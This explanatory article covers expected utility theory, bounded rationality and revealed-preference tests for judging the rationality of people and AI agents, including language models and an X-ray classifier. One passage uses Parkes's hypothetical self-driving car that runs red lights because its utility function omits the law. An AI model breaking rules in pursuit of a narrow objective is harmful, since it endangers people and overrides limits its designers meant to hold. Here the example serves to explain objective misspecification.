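# How rational artificial agents are compared with people, and how transparency helps to verify it

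## What does it mean to maximise expected utility, and why is it the standard for machines?

Expected utility theory describes how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, firm or computer program) follows the theory by picking the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by how likely each one is. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738. Economists widely adopted it in the 1950s as a model of how people decide, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it as a specification for the agents they wanted to build. People depart from the theory in systematic ways. Some economists and computer scientists expect machines to follow it more closely, which raises the question of how an outsider could check.

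### Credence, utility and a decision about an umbrella

The theory uses two kinds of number. A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. A *utility* measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it to mean only strength of preference, whatever the preference is for.

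Utility also differs from money. Bernoulli's example was a lottery ticket, on sale for 9,000 ducats, with an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. An extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many, so a rich man can sensibly buy the ticket while a pauper cannot, even though the odds and prizes are the same for both.

Write *a* for an action, *s* for a state of the world that the agent does not control, Cr for credence and U for utility. The expected utility of *a* is then

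EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

where the sum runs over all the states. To maximise expected utility is to choose an action that no available alternative beats on this total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
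| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. With the same utilities, leaving it is better once the credence in rain drops below one half.

Now suppose the utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for dry but encumbered and 8 for dry and free. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher than taking it, at 4.4 against 4. This is because the middle outcome was halfway between worst and best in the original table and is now only a third of the way up. A decision under uncertainty therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking, which raises the question of how an agent is supposed to determine those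 sizes.

### The four axioms and what they prove

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived utilities from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. We adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and every decision would stay the same.

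This procedure assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dropped that assumption. They started with only preferences among lotteries and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for expected utility to describe them. Decision theorists now usually state the resulting theorem with four such conditions, called axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This seems reasonable for two investment portfolios, but less so for a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty, since a thoughtful person might have no view at all about which is better. For economists who equate preference with choice, the axiom holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. It remains doubtful for most philosophers,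 who take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

*Transitivity* requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A car buyer can violate it by comparing one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and the third on looks.

*Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked by preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, as the 3/4 lottery was for Bangkok. It follows that even a terrible outcome is worth risking for a gain if its chance is small enough. Many people deny this when the outcome is their own death and the gain is $10, yet they will accept a small risk of being killed by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note they have dropped.

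*Independence* requires that the choice between two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, they must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam. This is hard to dispute in the abstract, but in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate it without seeming foolish.

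Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. By continuity, each outcome is as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Independence then allows an outcome to be replaced by its equivalent lottery wherever it appears, so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is higher.

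Most real decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy suitable axioms, they determine a single set of credences as well as a utility function, even when the actions' outcomes depend on unknown states of the world. For example, someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize must think heads more likely.

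Philosophers still dispute the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to ends one already has. It also lists four phenomena that the theory has difficulty with: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. In particular, hard-to-compare goods challenge the completeness axiom, and risk aversion challenges the independence axiom.

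### Money pumps and long runs

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose something and gain nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 1 unit each time. The agent accepts every trade because it prefers what it is offered to what it has. It ends up with A again but is 3 units poorer, and its preferences would lead it to accept the same trades again. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

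Cyclic preferences like these can arise from ordinary trade-offs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original example from 1955. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in pay. But the academic prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the pay gap between them is large enough to outweigh the prestige. A dean who knows these preferences can charge the academic $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the dean is $60 richer and the academic has the original contract again.

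Gustafsson concedes that the simple money pump may fail against an agent that foresees the whole series of offers, since it may refuse the first one. He constructs other versions meant to exploit agents with foresight, and uses them to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only something just short of a money pump. It is disputed whether an agent must obey the axioms to avoid such losses. A parallel argument for credences uses a set of bets that guarantees a loss, called a "Dutch book".

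A different defence appeals to the long run. If an agent faces the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the laws of large numbers make it overwhelmingly likely that its average gain per trial will be close to the expected utility of a single trial. The standard objection is that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most. Repeated decisions are also not always independent, since a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. The long-run argument seems to suit a program that places thousands of similar bids a day better than a person, although bids in one market are seldom independent either.

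### Calculating expected utility and behaving as if one did

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility only sometimes describes how it makes decisions. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) presents Bernoulli's theory as a procedure in which the agent determines the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the agent ranks the lotteries and chooses the top one without calculating utilities. A theorist derives the utility function afterwards from that ranking.

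Economists have mostly settled for this weaker claim. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They did not think it would count against the theory if people denied making such calculations or psychologists found no trace of them. The AI lecture slides *Rational Decisions* draw the same distinction, noting that an agent can be entirely rational without ever representing utilities or probabilities. For example, an agent could play noughts and crosses rationally by looking up the best reply to every position in a printed table.

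An agent can also calculate expected utilities without making choices that fit any single utility function. For example, a program could carry out every step of Bernoulli's procedure on utilities that it redraws at random before each decision.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically regard credences and utilities as psychologically real, while economists regard them as a way of representing preferences. Okasha argues that the philosophers' reading is better for describing agents, but that the economists' reading is indispensable for saying how agents ought to choose. The representation theorems cannot settle which reading is right because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences that fit an expected-utility description also fit descriptions on which the agent has credences that break the laws of probability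 and maximises something else. So a study of choices alone can support the claim that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, but cannot show whether its inner workings actually do so.

### Why AI took over the standard

A programmer cannot write down the right response to every situation a machine might meet, because nobody can foresee them all. With expected utility, the programmer instead states the objective as a number and the machine's information as probabilities, and the machine searches for the best action. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's slides for an AI course at Berkeley, says that a rational agent should choose the action that maximises expected utility, given what it knows. The slides also explain why AI needs more than a ranking of outcomes. A game program that plans against the worst possible reply needs only a ranking of positions, but once it has to average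 over chances, the size of each number matters too, as it did for the walker with the umbrella.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the usual mathematical model of an AI agent acting on incomplete information, the partially observed Markov decision process, is a special case of a decision problem already familiar to economists.

Economists have long written about *homo economicus*, a perfectly rational agent that real people fail to resemble. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, a review in *Science*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe AI researchers as trying to build such an agent, which the review names *machina economicus*. If the researchers succeed, or come close enough, economic theory may fit machines better than it ever fitted people. That would matter most for theories about the design of markets and other institutions, which often assume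 that participants reason flawlessly about their own interests. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview published by Harvard SEAS on the same day as the review, David Parkes gave internet advertising as an existing example. Automated bidders report their budgets and goals to a search engine's auction, much as economists' models of truthful bidding require, and human societies have few arrangements like it.

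Parkes acknowledged that the thesis depends on what machines can compute. Researchers had recently produced a program that effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a restricted two-player form of poker, but doing so had taken decades. Parkes did not expect perfect rationality to be achievable in many complex real-world settings, because some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. *Machina economicus* might therefore need its own economic theories of bounded rationality, to describe how finite machines fall short of perfect rationality.

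A further difficulty was less visible in 2015. The poker program and the advertising bidders had explicit objectives written by people, but the language models behind today's AI agents first learn to predict text, then undergo training that rewards some outputs over others. Hadfield and Koh accept that such systems are products of optimisation, and they cite experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook economic agents. They also cite work that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. A model produced by optimisation may still make choices that violate the four axioms. Researchers have to test whether a language model satisfies them, whereas they can come close to reading the answer off the design of a program with an explicit utility function.

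A machine that passed every such measurement might still behave badly, because the theory does not judge its goals, only how it pursues them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate. The axioms allow selfishness, and also allow a parent to prefer dying to letting a child die. Parkes gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the city as fast as possible, which might run red lights after weighing the time saved against the chance of being caught. Suppose its utility function subtracts 1 for each minute of travel and 100 for a fine, and counts nothing else. Running a light that saves two minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a fine gains 2 and loses 1 in expectation, so stopping would be a mistake by the car's own utilities. Better reasoning would not help, because the fault lies in what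 the designers left out of the utility function. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an employment contract, which can never cover every case, and add that designers of present AI agents cannot even be sure what objective an agent has ended up with.

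## How does bounded rationality differ from ideal rationality?

An ideally rational agent always chooses an action with the highest expected utility, and needs no time or computing resources to work out which action that is. Real agents have limited time, memory, information and computing power, and bounded rationality means deciding well within those limits. Researchers disagree about what counts as deciding well, and so about what standard an agent should have to meet, though few doubt that people and machines both have these limits.

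### Why no physical agent is ideally rational

The walker with the umbrella had only two actions to compare, but an agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to evaluate them all, and adding one more step would raise that to about 30,000 years. Good search methods rule out many plans without evaluating them, but usually too few to offset this growth.

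Calculating the credences can be just as hard. A medical program might store a network of which diseases and symptoms directly affect which others. Exact inference means working out precisely how likely each disease is, given a patient's symptoms. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve many other problems quickly, such as timetabling, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

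Logic creates a further difficulty, which faster hardware would not remove. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement of mathematics follows from anything. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. It must be equally sure of every other logical truth, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed, which only observation can settle, from uncertainty about the digit, which thinking alone can settle. Standard probability theory allows only for the first kind.

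Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, leaves out all these limits. AIXI considers every computable way its environment might work and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. It updates the weights as it observes and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because the weights come from a "universal" prediction method that no program can compute. The method is still a useful benchmark. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

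### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, proposed that people *satisfice*: they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five. A satisficer needs only an aspiration level and a way to recognise an option that meets it, not a complete list of options or a utility for each outcome.

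The aspiration level is hard to choose because an agent that sets it too low misses better options it could easily have found, and one that sets it too high may never stop searching. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected that satisficing is useful for describing real decision-makers but had not produced a general account of how a bounded agent ought to work. Economists could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as given.

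In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I is the ordinary ideal, which maximises expected utility as if deliberation took no time or effort.

Suppose an agent can think before deciding. The first second of thought adds 3 to the decision's expected value, the next adds 1.5, and the next 0.75, halving each time. Each second also costs 1, perhaps because a taxi is waiting.

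| Seconds of thought | Added by the last second | Total added | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 5.625 | 4 | 1.625 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 6 | −0.09 |

The agent should stop after two seconds, with a net gain of 2.5, because a third second would improve the decision by 0.75 but the delay would subtract 1. A type II rational agent therefore acts on an answer that it knows it could improve. An agent that ignored the delay would never stop, since every extra second improves the decision a little, and by the sixth second it would be worse off than if it had not thought at all.

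In this example, an agent does best to stop as soon as another second of thinking would gain less than it loses, because the gains shrink steadily. If the first second gained only 0.5 and the next gained 5, an agent following this rule would not start thinking, and would miss a net gain of 3.5 after subtracting 1 for each second.

The table also relies on the agent knowing in advance what each second will add. In practice it would have to estimate this, and estimating takes time too. Suppose each estimate reduces the agent's result by 0.2. An agent that makes one before every second makes three, the last of which leads it to stop, and ends up with 1.9. An agent built to think for exactly two seconds about problems like this one makes no estimates and gets the full 2.5. Estimating is worthwhile only if problems vary enough for a fixed rule to do badly, and working out whether they do would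 also take time.

### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian end this regress by having the designer choose which program the agent should run. They distinguish four notions of rationality, which chess illustrates.

A *perfectly rational* player makes the best possible move at every moment, taking the clock into account. No real computer can play this way, because the best move usually takes too long to find. A *calculatively rational* program eventually returns the move that was best when it started computing. It can find that move by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian warn that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program with *metalevel rationality*, which is how they interpret Good's type II rationality, examines whichever positions lead to the best choice within the time limit. Working out which positions those are may be harder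 than choosing a move. A *bounded-optimal* player runs the program that scores best on average among all the programs its computer can run. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) lists Russell's notions slightly differently, with Simon's bounded rationality in place of metalevel rationality.

The formal definition of bounded optimality needs four ingredients: a machine M, the set L of programs that M can run, a set of environments E with probabilities p(E), and a utility function U that scores how events turn out. The value of a program *l* is

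V(l) = Σ_E p(E) × U(what happens in E when M runs l)

and a bounded-optimal program is one in L with the highest V. For perfect rationality, the maximum is instead over every possible way of turning observations into actions, including those that no program on M could carry out in time.

U belongs to the designer, and a bounded agent can even score higher on it by pursuing some other reward.

Which program is best depends on the environment as well as the machine. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine with three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the machine should run the slowest rule. Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds and that an unfinished rule is worth nothing. The slowest rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time,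 so running it is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule has a 50% chance, so running it is worth 0.25.

They applied the same reasoning to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and must finish with each letter before the next arrives. Their program ran a sequence of neural networks, from fast and rough to slow and accurate, and used the best answer it had when time ran out. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the sequence did roughly 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

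A bounded-optimal program always exists for a machine with finite memory, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs and one of them must score at least as well as the rest. That program can be very hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which plays the best chess. They also proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, once problems are complex enough, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any program does on the original machine. Under the strict definition, a tester can show that a program falls short by finding a better one for the same computer, but would need something close to a mathematical proof to show that no better one exists.

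### Applying the idea to people

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. In resource-rational analysis, the programs are heuristics, or simple methods of reaching a judgement, that a human brain could carry out. The best heuristic is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

A researcher first defines the problem that a mental ability solves, then specifies the basic operations available to the mind and the resources each one uses. The researcher then uses these to derive the heuristic that best balances accuracy against resource use, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, unless the assumptions are already realistic enough.

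Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people do not have to solve this optimisation problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved it, so a person facing a decision can often just apply a simple rule. They use the approach to explain many human biases as effects of limited resources. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their framework as a way to model the mind, not as a new standard for judging it.

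One of their examples resembles the stopping problem. In many experiments, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right. They earn points for correct answers and work at their own pace, so spending longer on one judgement leaves less time for the rest. Researchers have calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering. People gather more than that, even though psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly.

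### A standard of coherence for unfinished reasoning

The standards so far concern decisions, but limits on computation also raise the question of what it means for credences to be coherent when an agent has not worked out all their logical consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues answer this question with *logical induction*, which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

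"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day as a slow theorem-prover produces new theorems. Each probability is also the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The traditional Dutch book standard requires that no set of bets guarantee the reasoner a loss, and only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet it. The weaker logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trader who uses an efficient program and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from the reasoner over time.

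Suppose the reasoner prices every statement of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who keeps selling these shares receives 20 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average. If the price never changed, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore move its price towards 10 cents for digits it cannot calculate quickly. It also learns that a computation cannot output both 0 and 1, and prices the two claims accordingly before it can run the computation.

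Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which they could together make almost no profit. In the limit, its probabilities become fully coherent. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* explains that the market cannot simply pay out when someone proves a statement, because its prices would then estimate whether the statement is provable rather than whether it is true. Logical induction instead values shares across all assignments of true and false that are consistent with the theorems proved so far. Even a statement that nobody can ever prove or refute then gets a sensible price, and the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1.

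Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, does not choose what to reason about, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. The criterion is also of little use for testing. Changing the reasoner's probabilities on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so no finite record of those probabilities could show that it fails.

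### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

The main objection to these theories is that a theorist can blame any mistake on the agent's limits. In the example above, an agent that thinks for five seconds should have stopped after two. But if the penalty for each second were 0.15 instead of 1, five seconds would be exactly right, and if it were 4, the agent would be right not to think at all. A theorist who can choose the penalty after watching the agent can justify any stopping time. A commenter on the forum post *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* complained that the phrase "within the limits of their intelligence" can "excuse any error, bias, and failure".

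*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2022) studies an agent that can gather information, at a cost, before choosing from a menu of actions. It proves that if we know the cost of information exactly but not the agent's utility function, almost any pattern of choices from a single menu could be optimal for some utility function. The costs do, however, restrict how choices from one menu can relate to choices from another.

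To answer this objection, a researcher must measure the costs, or at least fix them before looking at the choices they are supposed to explain. Economists who study *rational inattention*, the theory that people allocate limited attention as well as they can, have developed tests of this kind. In the best-known one, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out in 2015 what choices must look like if attention has a cost that does not depend on the rewards at stake.

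*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. Depending on the round, a correct answer earned them a 5, 40, 70 or 95 per cent chance of winning a fixed cash prize. Paying people in chances reveals the relative utilities of the rewards, because anyone who maximises expected utility values a 40 per cent chance of a prize eight times as much as a 5 per cent chance. Participants were right 67, 71, 72 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively, as the chance of winning rose.

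These results contradict the theory that people have a fixed capacity for attention and always use it as well as they can. Participants reached 71 per cent accuracy when the reward was 40 points. If they had looked as carefully when it was 5, their average winnings would have risen from 3.35 points to 3.55.

The results are consistent with the theory that attention is costly. The extra accuracy was worth only 0.2 points when the reward was 5, and participants did not make the effort. It was worth 1.6 points when the reward was 40, and they did. Both choices are optimal if looking more carefully costs between 0.2 and 1.6 points. If the results had been reversed, with 71 per cent accuracy for the small reward and 67 per cent for the large one, the extra care would have had to cost less than 0.2 points and more than 1.6, which is impossible. The theory can therefore be tested even though nobody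 has measured the cost of attention, because the test assumes that this cost is the same in both rounds.

Caplin and colleagues also rejected fixed capacity for recognising shapes and counting dots, but not for judging angles, where higher rewards often made no difference. Average choices in the shape and angle tasks violated Caplin and Dean's condition for costly attention, though chance variation can produce small violations.

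The same tests work on a machine that learns. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied them to CheXNeXt, a neural network that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Training a network means adjusting it to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors, so the loss has the same role as rewards do for people. Caplin and his colleagues trained versions of the network with weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on errors in pneumonia cases, which made up about 1.3 per cent of the 112,120 images.

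After the confidence scores were adjusted, the version trained with a weight of 0.7 did best on all three losses. If training simply found the best network it could, each version would have done best on its own loss. On the loss with a weight of 0.99, the 0.7 version scored 0.01365, against 0.01370 for the version trained on that loss. The difference is less than half of one per cent, but Caplin, Martin and Marx could reject fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for results of this kind. A classifier must learn to tell cases apart as well as choose a label for each, and the adjustments engineers make to get the right labels can weaken the incentive to learn.

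The X-ray network passed the test for costly learning, but only narrowly. When Caplin, Martin and Marx resampled their data, the estimates satisfied the condition in 53 per cent of the samples. They call the costs "pseudo-costs" because they inferred them from the network's predictions, and the costs may have nothing to do with the computing power it used. Passing the test means the network behaves as if learning were costly. To show that it makes good use of its real resources, a researcher would have to measure running time, memory or energy and check that these explain its behaviour.

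### Comparing people with machines

People and machines are bounded in different ways. Lieder and Griffiths assume that a human mind can count and recall memories but cannot apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating credences on evidence, in a single step. Its operations are slow, and it can keep only a little in working memory. A computer program can apply Bayes' theorem to a small problem almost instantly, but its training may have rewarded something other than good decisions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from what their training optimised. The same mistake may therefore come from limited working memory in a person and from the training objective in a model.

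How rational an agent seems also depends on what it is compared with. *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* points out that someone who takes twenty steps to reach a door has picked at most one in a million possible sequences of actions, which is impressive compared with an agent that moves at random. But an unboundedly rational person could derive cures for diseases from physics and a few research articles, and compared with that person, the rest of us seem to act almost at random.

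In the stopping problem, the choice of standard can reverse a ranking. Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so that each step of thought reduces its gain by 0.001 instead of 1. An ideal agent, which loses nothing by thinking, would gain 6. The person's best choice is to stop after two steps, for a net gain of 2.5, and the machine's is to stop after twelve, for a net gain of about 5.99. Now suppose the person stops after two steps and the machine stops after four. The machine gains 5.62, more than twice as much as the person, and comes much closer to the ideal. But the person ranks higher when each is compared with the best it could have done, because only the person stopped at the best point. Scoring both against the axioms of expected utility shows how far each is from the ideal, but a researcher must also know how much each loses by thinking to tell which makes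 better use of its resources.

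## How can consistency be measured from an agent's choices?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both concern preferences among all possible lotteries or actions, but a tester sees only a finite number of answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) turns three theorems that apply to finite records into tests for language models and other AI systems. Each test uses only the agent's answers, so the tester does not need to know the correct answers.

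In all three theorems, an agent's answers satisfy a certain condition if and only if some set of credences, some utility function or both would account for them. Many tests of rationality rely only on the fact that answers violating the condition can't be accounted for in this way. The tester looks for a known error, such as a cycle among three options, so an agent that passes may still have made some other error. The converse rules this out. When the answers satisfy the condition, at least one objective fits them all, so no further test of the same answers could fault the agent by that standard, though new questions still could.

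### Probabilities and sure losses

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities an agent states for a set of events fit a single probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. We can treat each probability as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor sells the model half a ticket on each event and receives 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Exactly one of the events will happen, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.05 whether or not it rains.

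Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with stakes that add up to at most 1:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. In the rain example, L is 0.05. Without the cap on stakes, a bettor who could guarantee 0.05 could guarantee any sum by betting more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of language-model agents, sets no cap, so it uses Dutch books only to test whether probabilities are coherent, not to measure how incoherent they are.

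*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the same capped measure, L. L can also be defined without betting, as the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one probability moves. The model could make its forecast coherent by moving to 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.05 in each.

A computer can find L quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. This catches errors that are missed by checking only a few probabilities at a time. Suppose a model gives each of three horses in a race a 0.4 chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities add up to 0.8, so a tester who checks the horses in pairs finds nothing wrong. But all three add up to 1.2, which is more than 1. If a ticket pays 1 when its horse wins, a bettor who sells the model a third of a ticket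 on each horse collects 0.40 and pays out at most 0.33.

Probabilities can also conflict over time. Suppose the model now gives rain a probability of 0.5. Tonight it will read a weather bulletin, which it gives equal chances of being good or bad. Its probability of rain would be 0.9 after a bad bulletin and 0.3 after a good one, which average 0.6. A bettor can now buy a ticket from the model for 0.5 that pays 1 if it rains, and sell the model a ticket for 0.3 that pays 0.6 if the bulletin is bad. Tonight the bettor sells the rain ticket back for 0.9 or 0.3, and gains 0.1 overall after either bulletin. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that the largest sure loss of this kind is D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth, where D is the distance between its present forecast and the average of its later ones. In this example D is 0.1, so the largest sure loss is one eleventh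 of the model's initial wealth.

### Purchases and the cost of inconsistency

A shopper's record lists what they bought and at what prices. If they bought one basket when another would have cost no more, we can infer they like the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have cost less, they must like the first more, because otherwise they would have done better to buy the second and spend the change on something extra.

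Suppose a shopper buys apples and loaves on two days:

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples 1, loaves 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| Tuesday: apples 2, loaves 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

If a shopper buys basket A on Monday when basket B is cheaper, then buys B on Tuesday when A is cheaper, the two purchases imply opposite preferences.

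The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids this kind of conflict. If a chain of purchases implies that a shopper likes basket A at least as much as basket B, the shopper must never buy B when A is cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. The theorem assumes that the shopper always wants a little more of something. Without that assumption, indifference between all baskets would explain any record.

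The proof turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. For each purchase *t* we need a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion, such that for every other purchase *s*

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at those prices)

On Monday the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2, so Tuesday's basket must have the lower utility. On Tuesday it is also −2, so Monday's basket must have the lower utility. No utility numbers can satisfy both conditions. When such numbers do exist, they define a utility function with diminishing returns. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains that assuming diminishing returns therefore adds nothing a tester could check against such a record.

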